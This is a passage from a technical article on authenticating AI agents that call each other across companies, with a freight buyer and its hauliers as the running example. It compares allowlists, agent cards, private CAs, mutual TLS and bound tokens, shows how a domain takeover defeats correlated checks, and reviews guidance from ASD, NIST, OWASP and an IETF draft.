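- **Allowlist of names.** Every host name matches the buyer's entry.

The stored token issuer doesn't help either, because the attacker also controls the name login.carrier.example. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues rate a compromised legitimate domain as more severe than a malicious new one, partly because it subverts any allowlisting or manual vetting the buyer has done.

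Keys and CAs that the firms exchanged in advance still protect the buyer if an attacker takes over the carrier's domain. The attacker can't produce a certificate from the carrier's private CA, so the buyer's agent closes the connection. This only works if the exchange didn't depend on the domain. If the carrier emailed its CA certificate from an address at carrier.example, anyone who controlled the domain that day could have sent a false one. The same risk returns at every key change, because an attacker who controls the domain can send and receive its email, and might tell the freight desk that the carrier has a new CA. The freight desk should call the number in the contract to confirm the change before installing the new CA.

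People sometimes estimate the strength of layered defences by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose each of the four checks fails in 1% of attacks. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together in 1 attack in 100 million. Now suppose that half of each check's failures come from domain takeovers, which make up 0.5% of attacks and defeat all four checks. The other failures are independent. These rates are invented, but they show the size of the error:

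```text
four independent checks:    0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01  = 0.00000001  (1 in 100 million)
with the shared cause:      0.005 + a negligible rest  = 0.005       (1 in 200)
plus a stored CA:           0.005 × 0.01               = 0.00005     (1 in 20,000)
```

Multiplying the failure rates underestimates the risk by a factor of 500,000, even though each check still fails in exactly 1% of attacks. Adding a fifth check that depends on the domain would leave the combined failure rate at 1 in 200, however well it worked against other attacks. The last line adds a stored CA that fails in 1% of takeovers, perhaps because the attacker talks an employee into replacing it. Even if this happened in 10% of takeovers, the combined failure rate would be 1 in 2,000, a tenth of the rate without the stored CA.

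Other defences can also fail together. An attacker who breaks into the agent's machine may get both the bound token and the client key. If one administrator account can edit both the allowlist and the CAs the buyer has stored, anyone who steals that account's password can replace both. Keeping the client key in hardware and requiring a second person to approve changes to a partner's entry would make these joint failures less likely.

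### A small deployment and a strict one

A buyer with twelve regular hauliers could choose between two levels of protection. Most of the cost is staff time, so the table shows the number of tasks, assuming each entry is reviewed twice a year.

| | Small deployment | Strict deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | exact hosts, with permissions and an owner | the same, with a second person approving changes |
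| Card | from the carrier's domain, with addresses compared to the entry | also signed with a stored key |
| Server's identity | public certificate | the carrier's own CA, for login and service hosts |
| Caller's identity | ten-minute bearer token from the stored issuer | client certificate and bound token |
| Outgoing connections | one shared function that checks addresses | the same function and an outgoing proxy |
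| Set-up | 12 phone calls and 12 entries | also 12 exchanges of keys and CAs, a private CA for the buyer, and a proxy |
| Yearly work | 24 reviews | also certificate renewals, key changes and tests of revocation |
| Still open | domain takeover, lapsed domains, stolen tokens, compromised partners | theft of the client key and login credential together, compromised partners, mistakes at onboarding |

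Carriers have little to do in the small deployment, since most of the work is in the buyer's own software. The strict deployment needs their cooperation, and a haulier with three lorries may not want to run a certificate authority. It also adds new ways for legitimate calls to fail, because an expired client certificate or a faulty proxy can stop every booking.

The small deployment is reasonable for quotes, where a successful attacker learns some postcodes and a collection date. For bookings, it makes the safety of valuable goods depend on the security of the haulier's registrar account. The haulier can improve this with little work by setting up one host for partners and one for their logins, each with a self-signed certificate, and giving the buyer the fingerprints by phone. An attacker who takes over the domain then can't get a working connection.

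The buyer can also limit how its agent uses a new partner. Eon's engineers added a setting called `auto_route` because they found that letting a user name an agent and letting the software choose one are different permissions. A buyer could leave automatic choice off until the partner has exchanged keys.

### What official guidance recommends

Agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, have issued joint guidance that is close to the strict deployment. They recommend mutual TLS for every call between agents and from agents to services, and a trusted registry that ties each identity to approved roles. The software should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and authenticate agents with a fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk,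 non-sensitive tasks, which would arguably rule out booking valuable freight without a person's approval.

The guidance's reason for mutual TLS is non-repudiation, which means that a caller can't later deny having made a request. TLS doesn't really provide this, because after the handshake both sides protect the data with keys they share. The carrier couldn't prove to a court that the buyer, rather than the carrier itself, had written a particular booking. Signed requests are better evidence because only the buyer has the signing key.

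The agencies recommend "multiple, overlapping layers of security controls" so that no single failure is fatal. They also note that risks often come from interactions between components, and suggest using System-Theoretic Process Analysis to find these risks. That method could reveal that four checks depend on one domain name, but the guidance doesn't discuss this case. It also doesn't mention agent cards or matching a service URL to a domain, or specify who should run the trusted registry when the two agents belong to different companies.

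The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. Their list includes MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, but not A2A. The project would focus on agents within an enterprise, and its first phase would leave out "external agents from untrusted sources". That excludes a seller found in a public catalogue, and it is unclear whether a haulier under contract would count as trusted. In November, Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST had received more than 600 formal responses, and still described the project as planned.

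OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, deals more directly with calls between agents. The list of the ten main risks for agent applications that OWASP (2025) announced in December includes insecure communication between agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* summarises the attacks under that heading, including forged descriptions of agents, discovery traffic that leads to malicious agents, and forced downgrades to older, weaker versions of a protocol.

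OWASP's remedies, as reported by SC Media, include strict allowlisting, signed manifests, cryptographic proof of identity and "kill switches" that quickly revoke a compromised connection. Descope, an identity-software company, quotes OWASP's advice on supply-chain attacks: "Enforce mutual auth and attestation via PKI and mTLS." PKI, or public key infrastructure, is the system of CAs and certificates. The advice doesn't specify whether to use a public or a private CA.

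*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, comes closer to addressing calls between two companies. It would require each organisation to define its trust anchors and its rules for issuing, replacing and revoking credentials. Where discovery affects whom an agent trusts, it would also require a verifiable link between the address the agent finds and the identity behind it. A registry entry could supply that link by including a key fingerprint. The proposal doesn't specify the format of such entries, and it expired in September without becoming an IETF standard.
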